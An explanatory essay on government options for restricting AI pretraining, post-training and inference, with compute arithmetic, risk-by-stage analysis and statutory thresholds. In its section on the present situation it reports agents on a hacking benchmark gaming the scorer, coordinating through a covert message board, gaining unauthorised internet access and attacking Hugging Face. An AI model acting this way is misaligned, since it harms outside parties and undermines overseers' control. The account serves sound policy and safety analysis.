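# Restricting AI training, post-training and inference as separate points of government intervention

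## How a model is pretrained, post-trained and run

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the most capable ones and sell access to them as chatbots and as agents that carry out long tasks like writing software. Many researchers, and a growing number of politicians, worry that such systems could help someone build a weapon or could escape human control. A government that shares this worry can intervene when a developer first trains a model, when somebody trains it further, or when somebody runs it.

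*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) treats restricting training, post-training and inference as separate capacities. A state may be able to stop new training runs but not to stop people from running a model that already exists. The tools for restricting each stage differ because the stages differ in the resources they use, what they produce and who ends up with the product.

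### Pretraining

Pretraining is the first stage of training and usually the longest. The developer gathers a very large body of text, and a program cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. OpenAI used a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens for its gpt-oss models, which anyone may download. It pretrained them on trillions of tokens, with an emphasis on science, programming and general knowledge, and filtered out harmful material, especially hazardous knowledge about biology.

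A model is mostly a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, plus a fairly short program that combines them with the incoming text. The weights start out random. At each training step, the model receives a batch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token at every position. The training software compares these probabilities with the tokens that came next in the text and adjusts each weight slightly to make those tokens more likely. After enough steps, the developer has a file of weights that the program can use to predict text very well.

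Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence “I really like chocolate” to explain how to score a model's next-token predictions. The model receives the first three words, and its score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to “chocolate”. A probability of 0.5 gives 0.69 and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.3, so lower is better. The pretraining loss is the average score over every token in text the model has not seen before. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of 2, equivalent to the uncertainty of a coin toss.

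In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that the other techniques in modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from next-token prediction. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist and has seen more of the evidence than most people.

Developers and regulators measure the work of training in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The standard approximation is:

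training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, every parameter takes part in two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. The formula omits some of the computation, notably the work of relating each token to the ones before it, but it is reasonably accurate. *Search From the Start* (2026) reports the compute budgets of several small pretraining runs. The largest trained a model with 3.3 billion parameters on 99.8 billion tokens, for which the formula gives 1.98 × 10^21 FLOP, compared with the reported 2.35 × 10^21. The formula's estimates for the other runs are also within about a fifth of the reported figures.

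Training a larger model, with 100 billion active parameters, on 17 trillion tokens of text takes about 10^25 FLOP (6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13). Many current models use only some of their parameters on any one token, a design known as mixture-of-experts. Only these active parameters count in the calculation, but the chips must hold all the parameters in memory.

### From FLOP to chips

Training at this scale runs on specialised processors in data centres. The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100, which cost around $30,000 in mid-2025, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* from If Anyone Builds It. An H100 draws about as much power as an average American home. Its peak speed is roughly 10^15 FLOP a second in the number format common in training, but real runs don't sustain that because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.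 At 40% utilisation, which is reasonable for a well-run large job, one H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second. At that rate, a thousand H100s take 2.5 million seconds, or about a month, to perform 10^24 FLOP.

Chip utilisation varies widely between training runs. The small Wikipedia runs in *Search From the Start* work out at only about 1.1 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip on H200s, which have the same peak arithmetic speed as H100s. The same project's larger runs, on newer B200 chips, averaged about seven times that. An estimate of a training run's size from its chip count, or the reverse, is therefore likely to be off by some margin.

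Training the example model, at 10^25 FLOP, would take about 3,200 H100s for 90 days. At the 2025 price, those chips would cost somewhat under $100 million, which is a lot for a university but not for a state or a large company. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, put the world's AI computing power in 2026 at the equivalent of around 20 million H100s, so the example would use about 1/6,000 of the total.

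### Post-training

A model that has only been pretrained continues text. It may well respond to a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training is any later training that changes a pretrained model's weights. It uses examples or tasks to adjust the weights, normally without changing the model's size. According to Raschka, pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the "harness", the software around the model that supplies it with tools, lets it apply the knowledge.

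In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to predict those answers, using much the same procedure as in pretraining. This can take very little compute. *PriFT*, a 2026 study of fine-tuning methods, reports fine-tuning a mathematics model of 1.5 billion parameters in about an hour on four H200 GPUs, and one of 7 billion in about two hours. The answers may come from people or from another model, and training on another model's outputs is called distillation. Microsoft AI (2026) chose not to use distillation for its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 because it believes a model should learn its capabilities rather than inherit them, though it acknowledges that imitation is faster. Some developers add a stage in which the model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other.

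Reinforcement learning needs no model answers at all, only a way of scoring attempts. The experiments in *PriFT* (2026) show the loop at a small scale:

1. **Rollout.** The current model attempts a batch of tasks, several times each. Here the batch was 128 mathematics problems, with 16 attempts at each for a model of 8 billion parameters, which makes 2,048 rollouts.
2. **Score.** A simple program checks each final answer and gives +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, with a penalty for answers that run too long. For code, the score can come from running tests. For tasks with no clear right answer, it can come from people or from another model.
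3. **Update.** The software compares each score with the average for the same problem and adjusts the weights, so that above-average attempts become likelier and below-average ones less likely.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts at a problem succeed and score 1 each, while the other 12 score −1. The average is −0.5, so each correct attempt is 1.5 above it and each wrong one 0.5 below. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, no attempt differs from the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need tasks that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails, and they need new ones as it improves. After each update, the altered model starts on the next batch. The *PriFT* runs repeated this loop 100 times, generating about 200,000 attempts in about seven hours on four chips.

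Rollouts are inference. While the model makes its attempts, its weights don't change, and the chips do the same work as when a customer asks a question. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes about 6, so inference is about a quarter of the arithmetic in a simple version of the loop. It often takes up a much larger share of the time, because generation uses chips less efficiently. An inspector who visited during rollouts would see a data centre producing text, which is one reason it is hard to tell workloads apart.

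Post-training's share of total compute varies between models and is not always negligible. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports chip-hours by stage for a model aimed at Indian languages. Its developers used about 35,000 hours for "continued pretraining", which is more next-token prediction starting from an existing model, about 17,000 for supervised fine-tuning, and 763 for the final reinforcement learning run. These figures exclude trial runs and failures. Microsoft AI built its reinforcement learning system to keep improving the model over many thousands of steps, whereas *PriFT* took a hundred.

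### Inference

Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs. A prompt goes in. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. The weights stay as they were. The standard approximation is:

inference FLOP per token ≈ 2 × active parameters

The example model uses 2 × 10^11 FLOP to generate each token. If its developer performed 10^25 FLOP of training in 90 days, the chips sustained about 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP a second. Running inference at the same rate, those chips could generate about 6 million tokens a second. That is enough to run some 64,000 copies of the model in parallel at 100 tokens a second each, far faster than anyone reads. Training takes three times as much compute per token as inference, so chips that spent 90 days training a model on 17 trillion tokens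 can generate about 50 trillion tokens with it in the next 90 days, whatever its number of parameters.

Real figures are lower, mainly because of memory. At two bytes per parameter, 100 billion parameters fill 200 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80. One copy therefore needs at least three chips to hold the weights, although its arithmetic would keep a single chip busy only a twentieth of the time. The chips must also read the weights from memory again for every new token. Operators reduce this inefficiency by serving many conversations at once from one loaded set of weights, and the 64,000 "copies" are these parallel conversations. But each conversation needs its own memory, which grows with its length, and reading long prompts and documents takes computing time that produces no output. Even at a tenth of the theoretical rate, the developer could run 6,400 copies continuously from the day training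 ended, without buying any more chips.

Much inference is not done for customers. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 went on serving users of Claude, and that most went on research and development. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), the company attributed about 12% of its research compute in one week of July to research driven by AI. Inference also produces training data. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that once AI does much of a leading company's research, the company would use 20% of its chips to generate synthetic training data and only 5 to 10% to run the AI researchers. These figures are one company's estimates and a forecast, but they suggest that a rule covering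 only public products would miss a good deal of inference.

### Who holds the weights

With a closed model, the weights stay on servers the developer controls or rents. Customers send prompts and get text back, and the developer can keep records, refuse requests or close an account. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights. Anyone with enough chips can then run or retrain the model without the developer's permission, and the developer cannot recall downloaded copies.

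Retraining a small model takes modest equipment. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026), researchers applied reinforcement learning to two downloaded models, Qwen3-4B from the Chinese company Alibaba and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. They used 92,000 tasks in six fields, including mathematics, code and science, with an automatic checker for each field. Training took two days for the smaller model and six for the larger on four H100s, which would have cost about $120,000. By the conversion above, six days on four chips is about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly one twelve-thousandth of the compute needed to pretrain the example model. A bigger model would need more hardware.

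### What a rule can act on

A rule can act on chips, on weights or on activities.

Chips are scarce, expensive and physical. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that only a few firms, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, can make advanced ones, and that they depend on machines only the Dutch company ASML produces. Computing power is also fairly easy to count. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic's description of it as “among the most verifiable inputs” to AI research. The drawback is that the same chips can be used for training, post-training and inference. Some proposals therefore count computing across all stages. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* proposes that developers report the total FLOP used to train and operate a model, with caps on both that total and the speed of computation.

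Training a model produces its weights, which are stored as a file. A government can decide who may have access to that file, require the developer to guard it, or forbid its publication. These controls work well until a copy leaks.

Activities are what people do with chips and weights, such as pretraining above a certain size, fine-tuning a model for a forbidden purpose, or using it for AI research. Rules about activities address the danger most directly, but they need definitions that still work when a company has reason to relabel its work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want to limit the computing power companies use to make AI more capable. They observe that the simplest robust definition would count everything an AI company does. They propose a narrower one so that safety work and outside access can continue,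 but would still rather count too much than too little.

Sources differ on whether "training" includes post-training. Barnett and colleagues list restricting training and restricting post-training separately, so by "training" they mean more or less pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls reinforcement learning "the second stage of training", and so counts it as training. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and the company's usage affects how to read its numbers. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. A LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), reports a later clarification that this figure includes post-training.

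The difference could decide a legal case. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^25 FLOP on pretraining and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP on "training", the model is illegal only if reinforcement learning counts, and a lawyer could argue about whether the rollouts are training at all. It is clearest to use "training" for pretraining and post-training together, and "pretraining" for the first stage alone. By that definition, what the Indian-language model's developers call "continued pretraining" is post-training, because it began from already trained weights.

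## How the choice of stage depends on the risk and on which models already exist

Barnett and colleagues separate restrictions on training, post-training and inference because a government may need one and not another. They reason that once somebody has trained a dangerous system, a rule against training it comes too late, and the government has to control how people run it. They would restrict training mainly with compute thresholds, amounts of training compute above which a rule applies. They would restrict inference to prevent misuse, or to stop AI systems from doing AI research without human control. They give no example for post-training.

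The three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to prevent the creation of AI much smarter than people until somebody knows how to make it safe. They call the paper preliminary, and other divisions are possible. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers requiring government approval at three points: training, the release of weights, and access through an API, which lets customers' software send prompts to a model on the developer's servers. It leaves out post-training, which MIRI's paper treats as a separate stage. MIRI's paper has no separate stage for publishing weights and covers it under proliferation instead. A government would need to think about both, because anyone can post-train a model once its weights are published.

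### Matching risks to stages

*Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from the legal institute LawAI, advises policymakers to decide which harm to address before deciding where to intervene. The right place to intervene differs a good deal among the risks that MIRI worries about.

Misuse happens at inference, because somebody who wants help with a pathogen or a cyberattack needs a running model. A developer that keeps the weights private can refuse the request. Leaving hazardous material out of the pretraining data can also help. If the weights are public, however, that person needs no account and can retrain the model to stop refusing.

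Loss of control, where an AI system pursues goals that nobody intended, can happen without a malicious user or a customer. It may even happen before training ends, because a model with access to tools can affect real computers during reinforcement learning. A rule that applies only once a product goes on sale does not protect against that.

Automated AI research is inference that leads to more training. The developer runs a model as a researcher and uses the results to build the next model. A limit on what customers may do doesn't restrict this, and a cap on the size of training runs restricts it only partly, because the research may find ways to train a better model with a smaller run.

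Model weights spread through theft or publication, which happen after training and often before wide use. Governments could require security and forbid publication. Barnett and colleagues point out that governments could also keep a model from spreading by preventing anyone from training it.

These aims can conflict. If a company keeps a powerful model to itself, outsiders can't misuse it, but only a few people can use it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that perhaps one to ten people would control a superintelligence built on the current path (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the same institute). A government worried about concentration of power would not want to prevent misuse by simply forbidding release.

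### Comparing the stages

| | Pretraining a large model | Post-training | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can do it** | A small number of companies and states | Developers, and anyone with open weights and a few chips | Developers, their customers, and anyone with open weights and enough chips |
| **Visibility** | High: thousands of chips for months | Often low: hours or days on a few chips | High in bulk, low for a single copy |
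| **If the restriction fails** | A new model exists, perhaps still in one place | An altered model exists, perhaps in many places | Harm may follow at once, though an operator can switch off a closed model |
| **Cost to useful AI** | Later models arrive late; present ones keep working | Less adaptation to new tasks, and less safety training | People lose services they already use |

The stages differ greatly in visibility. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) compares the electricity demand of a data centre with 50,000 H100 chips to that of a medium or large town. Retraining a small open-weight model on four such chips takes about as much power as four houses.

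A government can reverse most of these restrictions fairly easily. A developer can resume a suspended pretraining run from its saved weights, and can restart a suspended chatbot in minutes. The mistakes that nobody can undo come from allowing too much, above all from allowing developers to publish weights. But a long delay also harms people if it postpones a medical treatment, and lifting the restriction later doesn't help them.

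Developers use post-training to make models refuse dangerous requests and to correct bad behaviour. A blanket ban on post-training would therefore prevent them from fixing an unsafe model, whereas a limit on pretraining would not.

### Four situations

If no dangerous model exists yet, as Scher believed was the case in August 2025, a government can ban large training runs and still allow inference and small experiments. Inspectors then have to recognise large-scale training, but they don't have to judge what people use chatbots for. A training ban is enough only while no existing model is dangerous or could cheaply be made dangerous. Scher and colleagues worry about an innovation that makes much better use of fine-tuning or inference, because it might come with little warning. It could make a safe model dangerous within months, without any new pretraining.

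Suppose that one developer has a dangerous model and hasn't released it. A limit on pretraining is too late for this model, and a rule that applies only on release has no effect yet. Almost every other restriction still works, because the government is dealing with one organisation, a few data centres and, with luck, one well-guarded set of weights. It can forbid release, require better security, limit what the staff use the model for, and stop further post-training except to make the model safer. The difficulty is finding out what a developer has, and Barnett and colleagues list reporting duties, auditors inside the company and protection for whistleblowers as ways to do this. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), voluntarily commits the company to something similar in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Outside evaluators would get ongoing access much like an employee's, an arrangement based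 on the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks.

Once the developer offers the model to customers, it is too late to keep the capability from outsiders, and rivals can start training their own models on its answers. Every request still passes through the developer's servers, so the government can require the developer to check who its customers are, watch for dangerous requests or withdraw the model. But withdrawal now affects everyone who relies on the model. *Fast Company Middle East*'s "Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?" reports that in June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to restrict foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the models from all users.

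A few weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model called Kimi K3 and then published its full weights. If a model with public weights turns out to be dangerous, the developer cannot withdraw it. Theft is somewhat better than publication, because a thief may have reasons not to share the weights, and the authorities might face one holder instead of thousands. In either case, governments can then restrict only chips, the companies that rent them out, and what people do with the model.

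Chip restrictions would have to be much tighter to prevent inference than to prevent training. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would prohibit more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the weights of a 640-billion-parameter model but with no space left for its conversations. The example model of 100 billion parameters needs only three chips. A limit of 16 chips is low enough to hinder large training runs, but it would let many people run a dangerous model that had already escaped. Scher and colleagues concede that their framework focuses on preventing training and that controls on inference would have to be more invasive.

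### Why training limits still matter once a dangerous model exists

In their 2025 paper, Barnett and colleagues wrote that training rules would be "less relevant" once somebody has trained a dangerous system. They put it better in a later paper, with Scher as first author, where they wrote that governments would then need controls on both training and inference.

One reason is that other developers catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the pause elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. One dangerous model in a guarded building is a much smaller problem than five in five countries, and only a training limit that also covers the developers who are behind can prevent that spread.

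The other reason is that the first dangerous model is unlikely to be the most dangerous one possible. A model that can break into a company may be followed by one that can evade every attempt to shut it down. Anthropic's plans from November 2026 include a small limit for this purpose, a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model, according to the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026). The delay doesn't change the models Anthropic already has, but it gives the company more time to learn to control them before it has a stronger one.

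*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) gives a reason not to expect too much from limits on training. It models diminishing returns to compute and finds that the advantage of very large models over those of developers with modest budgets shrinks over time. If so, a limit on the largest training runs holds back the leaders while everyone else approaches their level. The paper concludes that restricting total compute may not be enough to keep frontier capabilities from becoming common. This finding is theoretical, and the paper stresses how quickly the field changes. Still, the result suggests using the time gained from a training limit to prepare for many people having such models.

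### Two plans and an emergency

Barnett and colleagues sketch two plans of their own that rest on opposite guesses about when governments will act.

The "Last-minute Wake-up" assumes that world leaders do little until AI is very advanced and has caused substantial harm. They deal with the emergency, then set up worldwide monitoring of AI chips. Strict limits on training compute are the core of the plan. Since dangerous models may already exist by that time, it may also need restrictions on their post-training and inference. Governments would ban research into more efficient algorithms, require developers to secure their best models, and limit what developers release. Inspectors could permit approved workloads if they had good verification methods, but otherwise the authorities might have to switch the chips off.

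The "Chip Production Moratorium" assumes that the hardware needed for dangerous AI may not exist yet, and proposes stopping the production of new AI chips. A chip shortage would affect every stage, and inspectors would only have to check that no factory is making more chips, without working out what existing chips are doing. Barnett and colleagues refer to dozens of highly advanced factories, while Scher more speculatively estimates that about three make the logic dies, the parts that do the arithmetic. With either number, rival states could check on each other quite easily. The "Chip Production Moratorium" suggests that one state might even impose the moratorium alone as a last resort, and that the moratorium could delay dangerous AI by decades.

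That depends on starting early. The paper, written in July 2025, cited a forecast that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years. At that rate, it would have grown about fivefold by December 2026. By Epoch AI's estimate, the present stock is enough for about 6,000 simultaneous training runs of 10^25 FLOP. A moratorium now would keep that number from rising, but it would not prevent any of those runs or stop an existing dangerous model from working.

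Scher and colleagues considered going further and decommissioning chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, instead of starting quickly with chips it already had. They decided against it to keep today's AI services running for ordinary users, in effect accepting a shorter warning time.

Neither plan is fast enough for an AI system that is already doing damage. Barnett and colleagues cover this case in an appendix on emergency shutdown, which deals only with inference. The authorities would first have to find the system's hardware, for example through its internet address. They could slow its spread by making cloud companies, banks and online job platforms check that their customers are human. Power grids and stock markets would need fail-safes against cascading failures. If the system runs only in data centres,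 switching it off is technically simple. If it has spread to personal computers, the suggestions are drastic: shutting down parts of the electrical grid, disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses, or releasing cyber weapons. Barnett and colleagues don't know whether any of this would work.

*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a study commissioned by California's governor, published in November 2026, calls for the state to have the authority to order emergency shutdowns. Such an order could stop a model running on a company's servers, but no single recipient could shut down a model whose weights thousands of people have downloaded.

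### Which situation holds now

The best-documented evidence comes from a test OpenAI ran in July 2026. It ran several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an AI agent must break into software and retrieve some data as proof. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and most were supposed to have no contact with one another. But METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents communicated through a makeshift message board, which they had set up in the service that supplied their software packages. They posted over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

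Many of the agents had impossible tasks and looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags. But they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags, and most of the attack seems to have been an attempt to find out how the scorer worked.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model involved as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to another OpenAI model, GPT‑5.6 Sol. So the harm came mostly from an unreleased model, during inference that no customer had requested.

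The behaviour had begun during post-training. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left a first note for other agents on 12 May, in the middle of a training run, and another got unauthorised internet access two weeks later. During one run that contributed to the prototype, training reinforced attempts to probe the surrounding systems, and these became more frequent. The prototype was comparable in scale to GPT‑5.6 Sol, so a compute threshold that allowed Sol would probably have allowed the prototype too. Rules on reinforcement learning, or on how a company runs its own tests, would have been more relevant.

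How dangerous the model was also depended on how OpenAI ran it. In later experiments, the tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when the company added the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT. OpenAI had not switched on its monitoring of the models' written reasoning for the tests in which the agents got into Hugging Face. That monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI responded at several stages, locking away the prototype's weights, pausing reinforcement learning on models it meant to release, and making monitoring compulsory for training and tests in which its stronger models use tools. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without any such safeguards.

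METR's account is limited because its investigators had six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI agents they describe as often unreliable to read the enormous transcripts, and agreed to let the company remove non-public information. However, OpenAI's own account matches METR's on the main facts. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

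By November the concern was about newer models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They said that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these unreleased models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Some think the problem can be fixed, and others want training to stop. The sources are anonymous, but what they describe would be a natural continuation of the events of July. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that “keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe” and that the company's responsibility begins in training.

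This is most like the situation in which a dangerous model exists inside a developer, and more than one developer seems to be in it. There are also signs of the other situations. GPT‑5.6 Sol took part in the attack, and OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. For a government acting in December 2026, the urgent measures are therefore restrictions on internal use and post-training, and security requirements for model weights. A government that relied only on a pretraining limit would be acting about a year late, though the limit is still worth having for the models that come next.

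The Hugging Face incident is close to ideal for the Last-minute Wake-up plan because it was alarming, well documented and not very harmful. Another of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls it a major warning shot and adds that it might be the last. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, no better behaved than these, could take over the entire internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A plan to act only after a disaster needs one big enough to persuade governments but small enough to leave them in charge, and there's no particular reason to expect another of that size.

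### When nobody knows whether a model is dangerous

It is hard to measure whether a model is dangerous, because people disagree about what counts as dangerous and a developer may discover an ability months after training. An article in Fortune (2026) points out that no test before release can cover every setting in which people will later use a model, or every tool they will use with it, since some of those tools don't exist yet. A government can therefore estimate how likely it is that a dangerous model exists, but it can't certify that none does.

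Scher compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog. You don't know where the edge is, but you know you are getting closer, so you should brake. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, uses the same comparison to argue against Amodei, who wants to slow down. If the edge could be anywhere ahead, driving more slowly only postpones the fall. On this view, uncertainty favours strict limits on training, set well below the level where anyone expects trouble. Scher and colleagues set their thresholds this way because a limit that is too high could be catastrophic, while one that is too low sacrifices some progress.

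Amodei replies that researchers learn about the dangers of AI partly by building more dangerous models. He argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to act as agents or seriously deceive anybody, so researchers would have had little to study. Today's models show in detail how things go wrong, so in his view an extra year or two would be valuable now. The July incident partly supports him, since OpenAI learned things from it about cooperation between agents that no 2023 model could have shown. But the argument has become a weaker reason to continue training, because researchers now have plenty of badly behaved models, which they could study for years without anybody making a stronger one.

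Even in December 2026, the disagreement is more about speed than about whether there is a danger. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. Lifland quotes Amodei's view that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not get there first and the benefits of AI are great.

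Uncertainty about whether a dangerous model already exists is a reason to prepare inference controls in advance. A strict training limit assumes that no such model exists yet. If that assumption is wrong, the government needs inference controls at once, and it can't build them in a week. It has to know where the chips are, have the legal power to order a shutdown and know whom to call. These preparations barely affect ordinary users unless the government acts on them, so they are sensible even for a government that expects training limits to be enough.

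### Regulating only harmful uses

Many people in the technology industry oppose any restriction on how developers build models. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Perault (2025) argues that the law punishes someone who attacks another person with a hammer but has no special regime for making hammers. Fraud and discrimination are likewise illegal with or without AI, so Perault wants governments to enforce existing laws and train prosecutors to do it. Perault also argues that rules on development burden start-ups, which can't afford the lawyers that large companies have, and do nothing directly for victims. The computer scientist Andrew Ng made a similar argument in 2023. More recently, the *Fortune* article made a related proposal to replace certification before release with continuous evaluation in the real world, much as society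 supervises drivers and doctors.

This is largely right for the harms that Perault mentions, such as fraud and the sharing of intimate images without consent. Each involves an offender and a victim, and a court can act afterwards, so a limit on pretraining would be a poor way to address a harm like fraud.

The Hugging Face attack fits the uses-only view less well. No user wanted it, and OpenAI says that agents can now take dangerous actions “that no human directed”. A defender of the view could answer that running a test is also a use, for which OpenAI should be liable. That is a fair answer, but it brings a developer's internal inference, and the rollouts in its training, under the law. The remaining dispute is whether the law should act before or after the harm. Liability after the event works when the offender has something to lose and the damage is small enough for somebody to pay for,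 which makes it a poor remedy for a pandemic.

The choice of stage also depends on how many companies a government would have to deal with. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, addressed to the British prime minister in August 2026, Ritchie argues that a government can make its request once to the few frontier companies or thousands of times to the businesses that build on their models, and that only the frontier companies have the expertise. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British policy, compares the leading developers to the largest banks, which the state regulates at source because so many others depend on them. A government can also regulate both models and their use, just as traffic law covers both whether cars have seatbelts and how people drive.

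Two proposals fall in between. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, would reserve frontier laws for exceptional dangers, such as mass casualties, and leave discrimination and surveillance to separate laws on use. A 2025 essay for the Carnegie Endowment proposes regulating large AI developers as companies, as American law does with banks and insurers, because rules tied to particular models or uses may miss the most worrying risks. This suits the present situation well because a duty on the company applies during pretraining, reinforcement learning and internal tests alike, so nobody has to decide which stage a rollout belongs to. But the duty binds only the company, so it doesn't cover other people who run the model once its weights are public.

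Perault's worry about start-ups is a reason to set thresholds high enough to exempt small developers. If the analysis in *Meek Models* is correct, those developers will eventually match today's frontier models, and the exemption will have to shrink to protect the public. No threshold would then protect both small companies and the public indefinitely.

### Whether early limits are less intrusive

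Barnett and colleagues argue that regulating dangerous AI after its development would take much more invasive measures than acting beforehand, and might be impossible. The comparison of the four situations partly supports this argument. A government can concentrate on a few dozen companies and factories before anyone has a dangerous model, but once one has been published, it may have to watch everyone who owns three high-end chips.

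But the early limits MIRI proposes are strict. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would place inspectors in data centres, ban certain lines of AI research and have intelligence agencies try to check what researchers are doing. They acknowledge that the treaty could enable some authoritarian abuse, but believe an uncontrolled race would create more opportunities for it.

The proposal includes a research ban because a limit on compute alone would become more intrusive every year. By its figures, the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three annually, so the smallest chip cluster that inspectors must monitor shrinks at the same rate. A threshold of 16 H100s would fall to less than one chip in three years, and the state would soon have reason to monitor home computers. Banning the research might prevent this, but it would restrict what scientists may study.

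Early limits burden a few companies and some thousands of researchers, rather than everyone with a computer, as late limits do. But early limits also restrict models that would have turned out harmless, and nobody will ever know which ones those were.

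## Restricting pretraining by limiting compute or loss

A limit on pretraining must use a quantity that developers can calculate in advance and inspectors can check. Legislators have so far used the amount of compute. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested pretraining loss, which measures the result of a training run rather than the compute used.

### How a compute threshold works

Before a large run, the developer knows roughly how many parameters the model will have and how many tokens it will be trained on, or how many chips will be used and for how long. Either pair gives an estimate of the FLOP. If the estimate is above the threshold, the developer must report the run, get permission for it or not proceed, depending on the rule. Officials can ask for these figures months before there is a model to test. However, two models trained with the same FLOP can differ greatly in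 what they can do, so most legislators use compute only to pick out the models that deserve a closer look.

| | Threshold | What counts | When the developer reports | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | 10^25 FLOP | All computation meant to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and synthetic data | Within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will | Duties to test the model, reduce risks, secure it and report serious incidents |
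| **California's SB 53** | 10^26 | The original run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | By the time of release; within 15 days for a critical safety incident | Duties to publish and report; fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| **MIRI's draft treaty** | 10^22 and 10^24 | Each training run, with a lower limit for post-training | Before the run starts | Approval and monitoring from 10^22; a ban above 10^24 |
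| **US order of 2023 (revoked)** | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Training | While planning and carrying out the training | Reports to the government |

Using the earlier conversion and assuming 40% utilisation, 10^22 FLOP takes 16 H100s about 18 days, 10^24 FLOP takes 1,000 H100s a month, and 10^26 FLOP takes about 32,000 H100s three months.

The European law presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk", meaning one that could spread across the whole European market. The developer can argue that its model poses no such risk despite its size, and the European Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk for other reasons. Developers don't need permission to train. California's law adds further duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and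 follow it. California counts pretraining and reinforcement learning compute together, so its law covers the earlier example of a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP of pretraining and 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, a total of 1.2 × 10^26.

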